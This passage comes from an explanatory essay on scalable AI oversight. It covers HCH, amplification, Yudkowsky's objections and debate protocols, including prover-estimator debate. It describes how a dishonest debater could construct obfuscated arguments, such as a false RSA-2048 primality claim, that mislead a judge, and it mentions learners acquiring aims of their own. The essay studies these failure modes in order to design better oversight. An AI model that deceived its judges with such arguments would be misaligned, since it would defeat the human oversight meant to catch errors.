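The question comes from a demanding standard that Christiano proposed. One reasoner *epistemically dominates* another if its answers take account of everything the other knows, so that an onlooker who has heard those answers would have no reason to change their mind on hearing the other's opinion. Suppose an AI recommends building a dam and has worked out that the dam will flood a village in a wet year. A tree that dominates the AI would also take the flood into account, and could give the recommendation a lower rating in training.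 HCH is *universal* if it can dominate every system in some broad class. Christiano assumed that if HCH needs a budget of N to carry out a system's computation, it should be able to dominate that system with a budget of kN, where k is a small fixed number.

One critic objected that understanding a computation may be much harder than carrying it out. A tree could copy every operation of the theorem-prover without revealing why it favours one conjecture over another. To find out, people might have to work out how an opaque algorithm functions and invent new theory, such as a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The work required might grow faster than any fixed multiple of N, or even any power of N.

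Some replies question whether Ramanujan's insights were so mysterious. In a well-known story, a friend read him a magazine puzzle about a street of houses numbered from 1 upwards. The numbers below a certain house add up to the same total as the numbers above it. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that produces every solution. If the house is number x and the street has n houses, the numbers below it add up to x(x − 1)/2. Doubling this and adding x gives the total for the whole street, so

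x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The approximations given by the continued fraction for √2 include 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. Setting each numerator equal to 2n + 1 and each denominator equal to 2x gives house 6 of 8, house 35 of 49 and house 204 of 288. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

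If Berndt is right, the insights did have steps. But learning to spot them still took years of practice, and people in the tree can't acquire that skill in fifteen minutes or pass it on in a page of text.

Another reply is to lower the standard and have HCH reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. This would be safer, but it would then also reject the insights that people wanted from the AI.

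### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised capability amplification in 2018, doubting that people who each have a day could together build an understanding that takes one person years. A tree of people could get round this by running a powerful program, with each person carrying out one small step, but then nobody would need to know what the program was doing. They would be like the man in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Everyone in the tree could mean well while the program worked towards something harmful. Amplification is supposed to be safe because people understand their own steps, so it may lose that safety if it gets its power this way.

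Yudkowsky also doubted that training could begin safely. He thought a learner powerful enough to imitate human thought might develop aims of its own.

Christiano answered that amplification starts with a weak system and tries to preserve good aims in every round, rather than putting them into a very powerful system all at once, so the gap between the overseer and the system in training stays small. The argument has the form of a mathematical induction, with the weak system as the first case and each round as the step to the next. Christiano did not think this made the problem easy. Buck Shlegeris, one of his co-authors, guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that nobody is likely to have the IQ-199 AI, because even a weak first system would have to come from a dangerously powerful learner.

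Polymath's members already had human aims, so the project can't address the worry about the first system, but it does bear on the step from one round to the next. Polymath11's members were probably not much less able than Gilmer, and he used standard tools, yet they didn't have his idea. People who differ only slightly in ability can therefore still differ greatly in the ideas they think of.

### Checking without discovering

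Oversight might need much less than this. If AI systems make the discoveries, people may only have to check them, as mathematicians have checked most of Ramanujan's results without being able to think as he did.

Debate is an oversight method built on this hope. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a weaker judge decides. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system wrote the code, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one library call. When the first cites the library's documentation, the second objects that it describes a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is in use.

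A debate follows a single path down the tree of possible questions. If the tree has twenty levels below the root, a debate covers about twenty questions, while HCH would need 1.5 trillion people. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few bits of the transcript a judge has to inspect. If the right answer depends on all n bits of a problem's description, the judge must inspect at least on the order of log n bits. For a million-bit description, log₂ n is about 20. The paper concludes that a judge may need to see very little even for complex tasks. But the path is useful only if the honest debater knows which questions to direct the judge to.

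### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trials with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and think it may limit amplification as well as debate.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which nobody has published. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues as follows:

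1. If the number had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, which is about 1.6 × 10^308.
2. The lower half of the numbers up to that point contains no factor, and neither does the upper half.
3. Whichever half the honest debater disputes, the same holds for each half of that half, and so on.

After about 1,024 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can check by division whether it is a factor. An honest debater who picked the right half every time would have factored RSA-2048, but one who guesses has roughly one chance in 10^308 of ending on the factor. So the judge will almost certainly find the last claim true and side with the liar, though both debaters know the argument contains a mistake.

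Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to cause trouble, because judges could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, the debater chooses many relevant-sounding sub-claims that support the answer, each of which would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is less than one in a thousand. The debater can then use them to support a false answer without knowing which ones are false.

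Honest arguments were long too. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater on a single step.

A shorter honest argument may not exist in terms the judge understands. An expert can be justifiably confident because of concepts built up over years, and an argument that avoids those concepts is much longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version for human judges can be too long even for the AI to write. For example, if its length grew as the cube of the length of the AI's version, an argument of 1,000 steps would become one of a billion. The Ramanujan question therefore applies even when people only want to check an answer.

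According to Barnes and Christiano, judges can trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. That holds when the argument is short enough or when it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A round goes like this:

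1. The prover splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
3. If these figures conflict with the estimator's earlier figure for the whole claim, the prover earns a reward for having said correctly whether that figure was too high or too low. A wrong call costs the prover.
4. The prover chooses a sub-claim for the next round, where the stakes are higher. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new figures.

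Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate is off by only about one point. The prover gains very little from errors this small, so hiding the flaw from everyone is no longer a good strategy.

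But an honest prover can also lose if the argument is fragile. The protocol requires arguments to be stable, as measured by a number ρ. If every sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε.

| Argument | Mistakes that could overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies find that a drug works, by two thirds to one third | A quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |
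| Most studies find that a drug works, by 50 to 49 | One | 50 |
| A proof has 1,000 steps, and all must hold | One | 1,000 |

Mathematical proofs are therefore among the worst cases for this protocol, even though they are the standard example of arguments that people can check in small steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and keep the protocol for the kind of evidence found in science or law. The Equational Theories Project shows that Lean can check proofs for a large group, provided someone has stated the claims exactly.

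The prover must also be able to answer every sub-question in its argument and find at least one stable way to split the problem. The human cases again cast the most doubt on this assumption. If the prover knows only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects its answer even when that answer is right.

The guarantee for the estimator holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 4,096 with four sub-claims and about a billion with ten. The proof builds the estimator with a method that requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the team corrected.

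Li and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in October 2026. The second debater either wins by showing that the argument is too fragile or picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. Suppose the first debater claims that most papers in a field support a conclusion, and lists two thirds of them as favourable. If no more than half are, at least a quarter of the listed papers must be bad or misdescribed, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. Over five levels, the chance is at least one in 1,024 per debate, so 5,000 debates would expose a false answer more than 99 per cent of the time. With 99 papers or sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements.

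Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better for these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Debate will still not work for fragile arguments unless debaters can use some further feature of the problem or of how people judge.

These results treat the human's verdict as the standard of truth and barely address how debaters learn to meet it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned and people haven't. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standard from verdicts. On some problems, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them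 after making only a fixed number of mistakes.

A few misjudgements can also cause many more mistakes in this model. For any fixed d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of dk mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause 200 mistakes, give or take a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner sees the correct labels apart from a few errors, and its error rate eventually falls to about the rate of those errors.

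### Starting each round from stronger members

Defenders of amplification can reply that human groups are a misleading comparison, because distillation makes the members stronger after every round. Training can also pass on skills that would never fit into a written message. This is a good answer to many of the difficulties Relay's players had.

The book project offers some support, because extra rounds of training on chunks of text generally improved summaries one level up. However, the last model OpenAI trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

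A model can even surpass the people or systems that train it. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models outperformed their supervisors. The paper attributes this to the strong model already having much of the relevant knowledge, which the labels only need to draw out. If so, an imperfect tree could still be useful for training a model. But the extra ability would come from the model's earlier training, not from divided reasoning, and the tree would still have to judge ideas it could not have reached.

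Distillation also can't supply an idea that neither the tree nor the model has. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the group it was learning to imitate. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level of difficulty, because a harder question needs several correct answers from the level below. Those losses were small enough for training to succeed, but the puzzles had exact answers and could be split reliably.

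Oversight seems to work better when the gap in ability between the overseer and the system is small. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, though every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Amplification could keep the gap small if each round produced a better overseer.

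Whether debate improves a judgment may depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found this difference between human and AI judges in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Amplification soon replaces the scarce human expert with a model that imitates them, so a debate that works with a human judge may stop working when the model becomes the judge.
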